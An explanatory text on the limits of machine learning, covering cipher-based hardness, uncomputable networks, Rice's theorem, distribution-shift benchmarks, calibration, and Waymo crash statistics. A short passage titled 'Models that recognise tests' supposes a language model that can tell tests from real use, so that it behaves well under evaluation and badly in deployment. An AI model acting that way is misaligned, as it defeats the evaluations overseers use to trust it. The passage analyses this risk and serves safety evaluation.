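Most of the lower bounds so far hold even for a learner with unlimited computing power, because the data do not contain the answer. A learner can also fail when the data do contain the answer, either because finding it would take too long or because no algorithm can find it. People call all three situations "impossible", but they have different remedies. More informative data can supply a missing answer, but may not help when no algorithm can find the answer.

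Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sort more than forty impossibility results into five categories by mechanism. Induction and indistinguishability cover missing information, intractability covers searches that take too long, deduction covers problems that no algorithm solves, and the fifth category covers trade-offs between goals. Their table also records whether each claim has a proof. Some well-known claims do not, including the claim that AI cannot be explained.

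### Learning to break a cipher

*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) compares two ways for Bob to send Alice a secret while Eve listens. With a *one-time pad*, Alice and Bob meet beforehand and agree on a list of random bits. Bob then flips the bits of his message wherever the list has a 1. Eve hears bits that look completely random to her, so no amount of computing would help her.

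With *public-key cryptography*, they never have to meet. Alice publishes an encoding rule and keeps the decoding rule secret. In a toy version of the RSA cipher, the public rule is to cube a number and take the remainder after dividing by 33. Bob encodes 4 as 31. Alice raises 31 to the seventh power, takes the remainder again and gets 4. Anyone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out the exponent 7. In practice, Alice multiplies two primes that are hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a feasible way to factor the product on an ordinary computer.

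Kearns and Valiant treat Eve as a learner. She can encode as many numbers as she likes, and each one gives her a labelled example of decoding, such as "31 becomes 4". If she could learn to decode from these examples, she would break the cipher. A 2,048-bit key allows at most 2^2048 decoding exponents, so by the formula for finite classes, about 142,000 examples are enough to predict whether a hidden number is even with 99% accuracy and 99% confidence. A good predictor exists, because Alice has one, so Eve lacks only a feasible way to find it.

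They used this idea to prove that, if RSA is secure or factoring certain numbers is infeasible, no learner can efficiently learn all Boolean formulae, all finite automata (simple machines that read one symbol at a time) or all shallow threshold circuits (a simplified kind of neural network). This holds even if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing.

It also holds whatever form the predictor takes, unlike many earlier hardness results. For example, learning rules such as "(A and B) or (C and D)" is NP-hard if the learner must return a rule of the same form, which means no efficient method is known or expected. Learning them becomes feasible if the learner may return a different form.

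Like the worst-case no-free-lunch theorem, this result concerns the hardest problems in a class. A class of networks rich enough to contain a good pedestrian detector may also contain decoders for ciphers, and no efficient training method will find all of those decoders. The result does not show how hard it is to find the pedestrian detector.

### When a hardness assumption falls

Nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is infeasible, and a large enough quantum computer could do it. The main evidence that it is infeasible for ordinary computers is that many people have looked for a fast method and failed. In October 2026, two other assumptions with similar evidence turned out to be false.

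*3SUM* is the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and *all-pairs shortest paths* is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every pair of points in an n-point network. Textbook methods take about n² and n³ steps, respectively, and two hypotheses held that no algorithm could lower these exponents. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's Claude discovered the algorithm and verified the main results in the proof assistant Lean.

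For a million numbers, the new exponent saves only about 1% of the steps, ignoring constant factors, but the consequences for theory are larger. Researchers had argued that many other problems were hard by showing that a fast algorithm for any of them would give a fast algorithm for 3SUM or shortest paths. These arguments no longer show that the other problems are hard. For one of them, a problem about triangles in networks, the new algorithm is fast enough on certain inputs that the old argument now gives a way to speed up 3SUM. Earlier proofs that 3SUM needs about n² steps covered only restricted kinds of algorithm, which don't include the new algorithm.

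The discovery does not break RSA, and factoring would remain infeasible even with a similar saving. Only a much larger advance would overturn Kearns and Valiant's conclusion. Still, a safety argument that relies on some task being infeasible should name the assumption, so that engineers know what to revisit if that assumption proves false.

### Networks that exist but cannot be computed

*Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* (final version 2022), by Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen, proves that a good network can exist even though no algorithm can find it. The paper concerns problems such as medical imaging, where an MRI scanner takes fewer measurements than the image has pixels, so many images fit the same measurements. A standard remedy is to choose the image whose components have the smallest total size, which favours images with few nonzero components.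 For each such problem, some neural network gives the right answer.

A toy problem shows why training might not find it. The task is to find the pair of numbers (x, y) with the smallest total size that satisfies ax + y = 0.01. If a is slightly above 1, the best pair is close to (0.01, 0). If a is slightly below 1, it is (0, 0.01). An algorithm can obtain approximations of a to any precision, but it must eventually stop. Suppose every approximation it receives is exactly 1. When it stops, a could still be slightly above or slightly below 1, and the algorithm returns the same pair in both cases.

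The two right answers are about 0.014 apart, so the returned pair is at least 0.007 from one of them. So no algorithm can guarantee an accuracy of 0.001. An accuracy of 0.01 is easy, because the pair (0.005, 0.005) is always within 0.01 of a right answer.

Colbrook, in *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, states the general theorem in terms of digits. For any K of at least 3, there is a class of numerically well-behaved problems with three properties:

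- No algorithm can train networks that are accurate to K digits, even if it uses randomness and only has to succeed slightly more than half the time.
- Some algorithm achieves K − 1 digits, but every such algorithm sometimes needs more training data than any limit set in advance.
- Some algorithm achieves K − 2 digits with very little data.

"Data" here includes ever more precise versions of the same measurements. In a numerical test with 8,000 training samples, two kinds of network missed the target accuracy by a factor of 1.5 to 3, and making the data about a million times more precise did not help.

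Colbrook and colleagues also found a condition that removes the barrier. Roughly, different images with few nonzero components must produce clearly different measurements. An algorithm can then construct networks whose error shrinks exponentially as layers are added, down to a level set by the noise and by how closely the image resembles one with few nonzero components. Small disturbances in the measurements cause only small errors. Some standard ways of sampling an image meet the condition with high probability.

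A University of Cambridge news release opened with the claim that AI "generally suffers from inherent limitations", though it added that not all AI is inherently flawed. The theorem supports only the second, more modest statement. It constructs a class of problems for each level of accuracy, and a particular scanner's problems may not belong to any of these classes. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* proves a related result for classification. If engineers fix a network's architecture in advance, training on many simple problems produces networks that are either inaccurate or unstable, even though accurate and stable ones exist. The result limits this common method but does not apply to every learner.

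These results also depend on treating measurements as real numbers with endless digits. Under that assumption, even a simple threshold test can fail. If an object's temperature is exactly 20 degrees, no finite number of approximations can establish that it is not slightly below 20. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024), in *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*, prove that such failures disappear when every number has a fixed number of decimal places, as numbers in a computer can. But they also prove that no algorithm can determine in general which rounded values faithfully represent the original problem, so a computation on rounded values is not guaranteed to answer the original question.

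### Learnability and the axioms of set theory

In 2019, Shai Ben-David and colleagues found a learning problem for which the standard axioms of mathematics (ZFC) do not determine whether a learner exists. In the problem, a website's owner sees a random sample of visits and must name a finite group of people who make at least two thirds of all visits. Each potential visitor corresponds to a real number between 0 and 1. Only finitely many ever visit, but the owner does not know which.

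The proof shows that learning is possible here only if the sample of visitors can be compressed. For some fixed number of visitors, it must always be possible to drop one so that the rest determine a finite group containing them all. If visitors were whole numbers, the owner could keep the largest and name everyone up to it. Real numbers cannot be listed in this way, but the *continuum hypothesis* provides a substitute. This is the hypothesis that no set is larger than the whole numbers and smaller than the real numbers. It implies that the real numbers can be ordered so that the predecessors of each one can be listed as first, second, third and so on.

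Given three visitors, the owner keeps the one that comes last in this ordering. The other two are on that visitor's list of predecessors, and the owner also keeps whichever is further down the list. The last visitor and everyone on its list down to the second kept visitor form a finite group containing all three. But Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that ZFC can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis. If the hypothesis is false and there are infinitely many sizes of infinity between those of the integers and the real numbers, no such compression exists and neither does a learner.

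*Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms* (2019) distinguishes this kind of independence from undecidability in Turing's sense, where no program can answer the question in finite time. The paper's learners are arbitrary mathematical functions, which a computer need not be able to run. If each visitor had a 64-bit number, the owner could name every possible visitor. The result still matters to theorists, because it rules out a quantity like the VC dimension that would determine, for every kind of learning problem, whether learning is possible.

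### Rice's theorem

Turing's kind of undecidability is more relevant to safety, because engineers would like a program that checks whether other programs are safe. *Rice's theorem*, which Brcic and Yampolskiy list under deduction, rules out a universal checker. It applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property concerns what a program does rather than how it is written. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

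Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever commands full throttle. Given any program P, an engineer could write a new program that runs P in isolation and commands full throttle if P finishes. The checker's result for the new program would show whether P ever finishes. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program. If one could, a program could run that algorithm on itself and then do the opposite of what the algorithm predicted.

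The theorem allows proofs about particular programs. For example, a program whose only command is "brake" never commands full throttle. A checker can be right about every program it approves if it may answer "unknown" about others. It will fail to approve some safe programs, but engineers can often rewrite a program into a form that the checker can handle.

The theorem also does not apply to bounded systems. A controller with b bits of memory and no new input has at most 2^b states, so after that many steps it has either stopped or started to repeat itself. An ordinary image classifier performs a fixed number of operations on each image, and a digital camera can produce only finitely many images. Checking all of them would settle whether the classifier is safe, but even for ten-by-ten images with only black or white pixels, this would take about 40 trillion years at a billion checks per second.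 Methods that check whole regions of inputs at once can be much faster, and engineers have used them to prove properties of real networks.

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that deductive impossibilities rule out 100% guarantees of security. This conclusion holds for a method that must handle arbitrary software, but it is too strong for a single bounded component with a precise specification.

### The measure-zero argument

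In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. One of the paper's main theorems is that the safe settings of a network's weights have *measure zero* among all possible settings, meaning they take up no volume, just as a line takes up no area on a page. Yao concludes that training will almost surely never reach a safe setting.

Suppose a detector brakes for everything warmer than a set threshold, every pedestrian is above 20 degrees, and everything else is below 10. If safety means classifying every object correctly with at least 1 degree to spare, every threshold from 11 to 19 is safe. A threshold picked at random between 0 and 40 would then be safe 20% of the time. If only a threshold of exactly 15 degrees counted as safe, the set of safe thresholds would have measure zero.

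Yao's proof starts from a safe setting and shifts the weights slightly to reduce its safety margin. Yao claims that an arbitrarily small shift can push the margin below the required level, even from above that level. But Yao also assumes that the margin changes continuously with the weights, so a small enough shift would leave such a margin above the required level. For example, if safe thresholds lie between 10 and 20 degrees and the required margin is 1 degree, a threshold of 15 has a margin of 5 degrees and must move by more than 4 before its margin falls below 1. The step works only for settings exactly at the required margin, such as 11 and 19. If any setting exceeds the required margin, the safe settings around it have nonzero volume.

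For the claim about training, Yao assumes that the safe set is thin because a safe system must satisfy many constraints at once. But a constraint such as "at least 1 degree to spare" normally removes only part of the set's volume. Only exact equalities, such as "t must be 15", make the set thin. Yao also claims that impossibility results for perfect safety apply to systems with a small permitted error. That proof treats the settings that meet a loose tolerance as a subset of those that meet a strict one, which is backwards. Every detector with an error rate below 0.1% also has one below 1%, but not vice versa.

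Yao's simulation is hard to reconcile with the theorem. Of 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. If policies this safe had measure zero, the simulation would almost certainly have found none. Their rarity among random policies is also weak evidence about training, which adjusts the weights towards a goal instead of picking them at random. A random guess will almost never hit the lowest point of a bowl exactly, but gradient descent can get as close to it as needed.

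Another of Yao's theorems has a sounder basis. Deciding whether a policy is safe for every combination of yes-or-no inputs is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is true for every combination of its variables, because a policy can be built to act unsafely exactly when the formula is false. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can do this for every policy. This limit on feasible time concerns the hardest policies to check, so a developer can try to build one that is easier to check.

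## Experiments that change the data between training and testing

The impossibility theorems for distribution shift show that a learner can fail completely in a new environment, but not how often this happens. To find out, researchers train models on data from one environment, test them on labelled data from another, and compare the results with those of an ordinary test.

Splitting a single dataset at random cannot show whether a program relies on an artefact of that dataset. Suppose doctors placed a ruler next to every lesion they suspected was cancerous before photographing it. The training and test data would both contain rulers, so a program that detected only rulers would do well on the test. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, warn that a random split can preserve such an artefact in both sets.

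Changing the data can expose this problem only if somebody thinks to test the program on photographs without rulers. These experiments therefore measure how closely particular shifts resemble the theory's worst cases and leave all other shifts untested.

### A rebuilt ImageNet

Researchers had compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet photographs for almost ten years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same website and a similar period and giving paid online workers almost the same task of picking out those that showed a given object. They also built a set of 2,000 photographs for CIFAR-10 in a similar way.

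Every model did worse on the new photographs. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the best CIFAR-10 model's fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. The CIFAR-10 model's error rate therefore nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. Chance cannot explain the ImageNet drop, because the sampling error for 10,000 photographs is at most about 1 percentage point.

Each extra point on the original test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test, and the ranking of the models barely changed. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the lower scores, which is that years of reusing the old test sets to pick the models with the highest scores had favoured those that happened to suit the original images. If that were the cause, the latest models should have gained little on the new images. The results do not rule out a form of overfitting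 that causes the same drop in every model's score.

Recht and colleagues think it more likely that the new images are slightly harder. They built three ImageNet test sets that differed in selection rate, the share of workers who had selected each photograph. Compared with their scores on the original test set, models scored about 12 points lower on the set with an average selection rate of 73%, 3 points lower on the 85% set, and 2 points higher on the 93% set. All three sets had correct labels and came from the same pool of photographs. The selection rate cannot be the whole explanation, because the original photographs had an average rate of only 71% and were still easier for the models than the 73% set.

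### Shifts from ordinary use

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications. The table shows results for six of them.

| Task and measure | What changes | Score without the shift | Score with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images (accuracy) | Hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Naming animals in camera-trap photographs (score that weights all species equally, out of 100) | Camera | 47.0 | 31.0 |
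| Finding heads of wheat (accuracy) | Location | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Classifying land use from satellites (accuracy in the worst region) | Year and region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Detecting toxic comments (accuracy) | All comments compared with the worst demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Completing computer code (accuracy on method and class names) | Software project | 75.4% | 67.9% |

A model can score lower in a new place because the task is harder there, rather than because the data shifted. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, which makes the heads harder to count even for a model trained there. For the wheat and satellite data, Koh and colleagues therefore tested two models on the same images, after training one of them partly on data from the new conditions. That model did much better, so most of the loss came from the shift. They did not have enough data to make this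 comparison for every task.

The study also tested three training methods meant to cope with shift. One makes the model's internal features statistically similar across environments, another searches for features that support the same classifier in every environment, and the third minimises the loss in the worst environment. All three helped with toxic comments, where the third raised accuracy in the worst group from 56% to 70%. On the other nine datasets, the only gain over plain training was 1.8 points on the camera-trap photographs.

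WILDS includes only datasets on which accuracy dropped, so it can't show how often natural shifts reduce accuracy. It excludes several datasets on which accuracy did not drop appreciably, including one on object recognition by cars in different locations.

Small changes can also worsen the performance of systems that control machines. The National Academies report describes a race in which a drone controlled by a learned program beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. After the organisers changed the track slightly, the human champions won easily. The report attributes this to training that did not carry over to the new track, and says researchers have seen similar results in car-racing games.

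### Accuracy on the line

The pattern in the rebuilt test sets is common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared the accuracy of more than 3,000 models on familiar and shifted data. For many shifts, the two accuracies, plotted against each other, fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet test and 98.4% among 162 models on satellite images. Older methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same lines as neural networks. Longer training or more data of the same kind moved a model along the same line.

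The fit is best on a *probit* scale, which converts an accuracy to a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If Φ⁻¹ stands for this conversion, then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v,

where u and v are the same for every model. Recht and colleagues give a simple account of how this could arise. Each image has a difficulty, each model has a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between them. If the difficulties follow a bell curve and the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every model moves down the probit scale by the same amount. They offer this as an illustration and don't claim that it is the true explanation.

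A move of 0.35, roughly the size of the ImageNet drop, raises a 20% error rate to 31% and a 1% error rate to 2.4%. Better models lose fewer percentage points, but their error rates grow by a larger factor. If the line extended to very rare failures, a rate of one in a million would become about five in a million, but a test of 10,000 images is far too small to check this.

These results are much more orderly than the theory requires. Bounds based on the distance between two distributions allow models that score the same on the old data to score very differently on the new data. On most of these shifts, such models scored similarly on the new data too, so engineers could predict a model's accuracy in the new environment from its ordinary test score, once they had enough labelled data from that environment to fit a line relating the two.

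*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports a way to estimate the line without labels from the new environment, using how often pairs of models agree with each other. Agreement followed a line in the same cases where accuracy did, and the two lines were nearly the same. A poor linear fit for agreement can therefore serve as a warning that accuracy will not follow a line either. This pattern is observed, not guaranteed, because no method works for every shift without labels from the new environment.

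*ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting how accurate a model will be when the data changes. It found that current methods fail when the groups in the data involve a strong *spurious correlation*, a link between a feature and the answer that does not hold elsewhere. The methods did better in tests on single categories of object, which had no such link.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found no such regularity in the tumour data from WILDS. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue. Artificially varying the training images narrowed but did not eliminate the spread.

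Models that are more accurate on the old data can even be less accurate on the new data. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) assembled 1,000 correctly labelled images on which models that did better on CIFAR-10 tended to do worse. It selected the images to produce this effect, so the result shows that such a shift is possible, not that it is common. Versions of CLIP (a model trained on images and captions from the web) that were trained further on CIFAR-10 did not show the reversal.

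The reversal also occurs in datasets that nobody selected to show it. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) points to three benchmarks that test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Their training data contain shortcuts that fail on the shifted tests, so a model that relies more on those shortcuts is more accurate on the original data but less accurate on the shifted data. On question-answering benchmarks, where the shifts were milder, the two accuracies were positively correlated, as usual.

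When models can rely on a shortcut, wrong labels in the training data can cause accuracy on new data to fall as accuracy on the old data rises. In one experiment in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the researchers gave handwritten digits colours that were loosely linked to their labels, then mislabelled some of the training images. Accuracy on the old and new data rose together when few labels were wrong, but one rose as the other fell when many were. In a similar experiment with satellite images, the two still rose together if training stopped before the models had memorised the wrong labels.

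### Models that tie on the usual test

The line compares models of different accuracy, so it cannot help an engineer choose between models with the same score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of one image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. On the usual ImageNet test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the usual test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated images.

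D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that do equally well on the usual test. The rules "warm" and "warm and upright" in the no-free-lunch example are a simple case of this, since both fit the training data and disagree only about objects outside it. With neural networks, the random starting weights can determine which rule training produces.

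Underspecification differs from a failure that the training data make unavoidable. For example, surgeons sometimes mark suspicious lesions with ink, and a skin-cancer program learned to rely on the marks. The marks may reflect something the surgeon knew that the photograph does not show, so a program has to use them to get the best score on those data. Every copy should then fail in the same way on unmarked skin. With underspecification, some copies may work well in the new environment, but the usual test cannot identify them.

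The same study found the problem in medical software. Ten copies of a program for detecting eye disease varied more in accuracy on images from a camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them were calibrated almost identically for each of the four cameras in the training data but clearly differently for the new one. Among language models, copies that rated the similarity of sentences about equally well differed widely in how strongly they associated occupations with men or women.

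A larger image classifier, first trained on a much bigger dataset, did far better on the same tests. It scored 55.5% on the pixelated images and 52.0% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The smaller classifier scored 25.9% on ObjectNet. But scores still varied between copies of the larger classifier, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points on images with very low contrast, compared with 0.1 on the usual test. A manufacturer that retrains a detector therefore cannot assume that the new copy will handle a shift in the data just because the old one did.

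### Confidence under shift

A drop in accuracy would be less dangerous if the model's confidence fell with it, because a backup system could then take over. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested whether confidence does fall, using 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. The study measured the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model assigns 90% confidence to a group of answers and 70% of them are right, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points.

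The table shows this gap in percentage points for the 80 distorted versions of CIFAR-10. *Temperature scaling* adjusts all of a network's confidence levels by a single factor, chosen using held-out familiar data. An *ensemble* averages the predictions of several networks, here ten, trained from different random starting weights.

| Method | Gap on the median version | Gap exceeded on a quarter of versions |
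|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 |

Temperature scaling works well on data similar to the training data, but its advantage shrinks as the test data becomes less similar. In a test on predicting clicks on online ads, it increased the median calibration gap to 11.3 points, compared with 9.7 for the ordinary network. Ensembles held up best in most of the tests, and about five networks gave most of the benefit. No method stayed as well calibrated as the shift in the data increased.

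The results were worse on inputs that belonged to none of the known classes. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria, then added DNA from 60 other classes to the test data. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right. A system that abstained only when its confidence was low would still have given all the wrong answers in this group.

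### Training at very large scale

Models trained on billions of images from the web do much better on many of the older shift tests. They may have become better at *extrapolation*, which means handling conditions absent from their training data, or their training data may now cover the test conditions. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) notes that CLIP's training data probably includes most of the image styles that researchers use to test it. Researchers can distinguish between the two explanations with experiments that control what goes into the training data.

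Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained versions of CLIP on datasets of similar size and tested them on sketches. A model trained almost entirely on ordinary photographs scored 19.5%. Adding other styles, such as paintings and clip art, but no sketches, raised the score to 30.1%. Also adding sketches of the tested objects raised it to 44.3%, so the other styles provided about 43% of the total gain. On very simple line drawings, the other styles did not help, apparently because the drawings shared too few features with the other images.

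Partial coverage could slightly lower the score. When the varied training data included sketches of some objects but not of those in the test, the score was 28.1%, lower than with no sketches at all. The model may have learned to assign every sketch to one of the objects it had seen sketched. Replacing these sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers raised the score to 36.9%.

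In an earlier experiment, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) used about 57 million web images, after removing drawings, paintings and similar pictures. CLIP models trained on these images performed markedly worse under distribution shift than models trained on equally large samples that included such pictures. The gap was consistent across the dataset sizes tested.

Researchers can also start with a finished model and invent conditions it is unlikely to have seen. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that the blur, noise and compression in an older test are common on the web. They therefore created six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. One large model trained on web images, choosing from 16 kinds of object, correctly identified 99.8% of undistorted photographs. Its accuracy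 on the new distortions ranged from 24.6% for stickers to 88.2% for a chequerboard of light and dark squares.

Further training on images with the same distortions raised these scores to 67.4% and 97.8%. Most of the errors were therefore reducible, since the distorted images still contained enough information to identify the object. The size of the original drop depended partly on the experiment's design, because Li and colleagues tuned the strongest distortions until either people or a standard vision model could only guess.

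They also tested 19 people, and the best models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions. This is evidence of extrapolation, because the models had probably never seen such images. But the comparison used whichever of the 58 models did best under each condition, so it overstates what an engineer could expect from one model chosen in advance.

In these experiments, large and varied training data improved extrapolation, but covering the new conditions in training helped more. The models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the sizes of these losses may not carry over to current models. Covering more conditions is a good way for a manufacturer to make a system more reliable, but it makes a high score on a familiar shift weaker evidence of how the system will perform in conditions for which nobody has collected data.

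### Models that recognise tests

A test is also unrepresentative if the model can distinguish it from real use. Recent language models sometimes produce text saying that they may be being tested, though this does not show that they behave differently as a result. But if a model can reliably recognise tests, it could behave well in any number of them and still behave badly in real use.

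## The record of driverless cars and hospital software

Systems in service provide evidence that no benchmark can, because they are used in real traffic and on real patients. This evidence is still limited, because nobody assigns trips at random to software or human drivers, makers keep changing their systems, and the worst failures are so rare that their rates are hard to estimate. The public records of driverless taxis and hospital software are very different.

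### Waymo's own figures

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs taxis without human drivers in several American cities. By the end of March 2026, these taxis had driven 220.6 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crash rates with a benchmark for human drivers in the same places. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* covers a September 2026 update that extended the comparison to the 271.3 million miles driven by the end of June.

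| Crashes per million miles | Waymo, to March 2026 | Human benchmark | Waymo, to June 2026 | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 0.29 | 1.61 |

Waymo compares its own crashes, taken from the reports federal regulators require, with human crashes, taken from police records. It counts every crash in which one of its cars made contact with something in traffic, whoever was at fault. It leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles. Because crowded districts have more crashes, it gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where its cars drive most.

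Waymo's published percentages imply that its cars had three crashes with a serious injury or death in 220.6 million miles. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 50. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of three or fewer such crashes would be less than one in 10^17. A 95% confidence interval based on three crashes puts the true rate between about 1% and 18% of the benchmark. If the cars are not safer than human drivers, only a large error in the comparison could explain the gap.

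Part of Waymo's measured reduction in injury crashes comes from an adjustment for crashes that people never report to the police. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes, though not the one for serious injuries. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 73% instead of 82%. Waymo's cars also often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag were also 82% rarer. The comparison does not adjust for the time of day, because Waymo has no figures for human mileage by hour.

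### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 736 crashes of automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of them. This filter matters because companies had to report even trivial contact, whereas people leave around half of all crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

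Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles.

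The San Francisco result seems to contradict Waymo's estimate of 90% fewer injury crashes there. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may be responsible, but the benchmarks also differ. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, where human drivers had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark was 7.25, because it gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most and adds unreported crashes. Waymo's rate of 0.70 is 90% below the higher benchmark but only 45% below the lower one. Waymo therefore has a lower injury crash rate in the city on either benchmark, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on which one is used.

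The IIHS study is not completely independent of Waymo. The company supplied the mileage, and two of the three researchers had worked with Waymo staff on a checklist for such comparisons. Still, the researchers decided for themselves which crashes to count and used their own data on human drivers, so the study's agreement with Waymo's findings on the direction of the result is useful evidence.

Both comparisons use the average for human drivers, including those who are drunk or distracted. Streetsblog USA considers this standard far too low, and Teoh and colleagues also warn that a system isn't necessarily safe because it crashes less often than people do. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re made a stricter comparison, with drivers of newer cars, in a study of insurance claims covering about 25 million miles. They found that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than newer cars with human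 drivers, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars in general.

These results apply only to Waymo. Teoh and colleagues also found 41 comparable crashes of driverless cars run by Cruise, a rival that withdrew its cars in 2023. They could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise had not published its mileage. Companies choose whether to release that figure, so the public record may over-represent those with good results.

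### Deaths

Waymo has driven enough miles to assess its rate of serious injuries, but still too few to assess its rate of deaths. RAND's figure of 275 million failure-free miles is based on a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, one would expect about 2.4 deaths in 220.6 million miles and 3.0 in 271.3 million. Even if nobody had died in Waymo's first 220.6 million miles, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 9% chance of the same record. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

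By August 2026, at least three fatal crashes had involved driverless Waymo cars. In January 2025, a speeding SUV hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco and killed a person in one of them. The line included an empty Waymo at a red light, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. Television reporter Bigad Shaban described the crash as the first fatal U.S. collision to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

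In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit a Waymo from behind while the Waymo was leaving the road to enter a parking lot. The impact threw him in front of another car, Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

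By these accounts, no Waymo started any of the three crashes. But the law firm Reyes Law points out that federal crash reports often contain the company's own description and do not establish fault. The firm counted 1,200 Waymo crashes in the federal file for June 2025 to July 2026, of which only the one in Tempe was fatal.

The data from Teoh and colleagues allow a closer comparison, because they count every driver in a fatal crash, whoever caused it, and exclude freeways. Human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been involved in about six fatal crashes in their 271.3 million miles, and two are known from its five areas in that period. A fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. This weakly suggests that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal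 crashes than human drivers, but with one more crash, the chance of a fleet with the human rate doing as well would have been 15%.

### When stopping is the mistake

The newsletter Understanding AI also examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12 more, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction, and in another 12, someone ran into a moving Waymo. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo, and responsibility was mixed or unclear in the remaining four.

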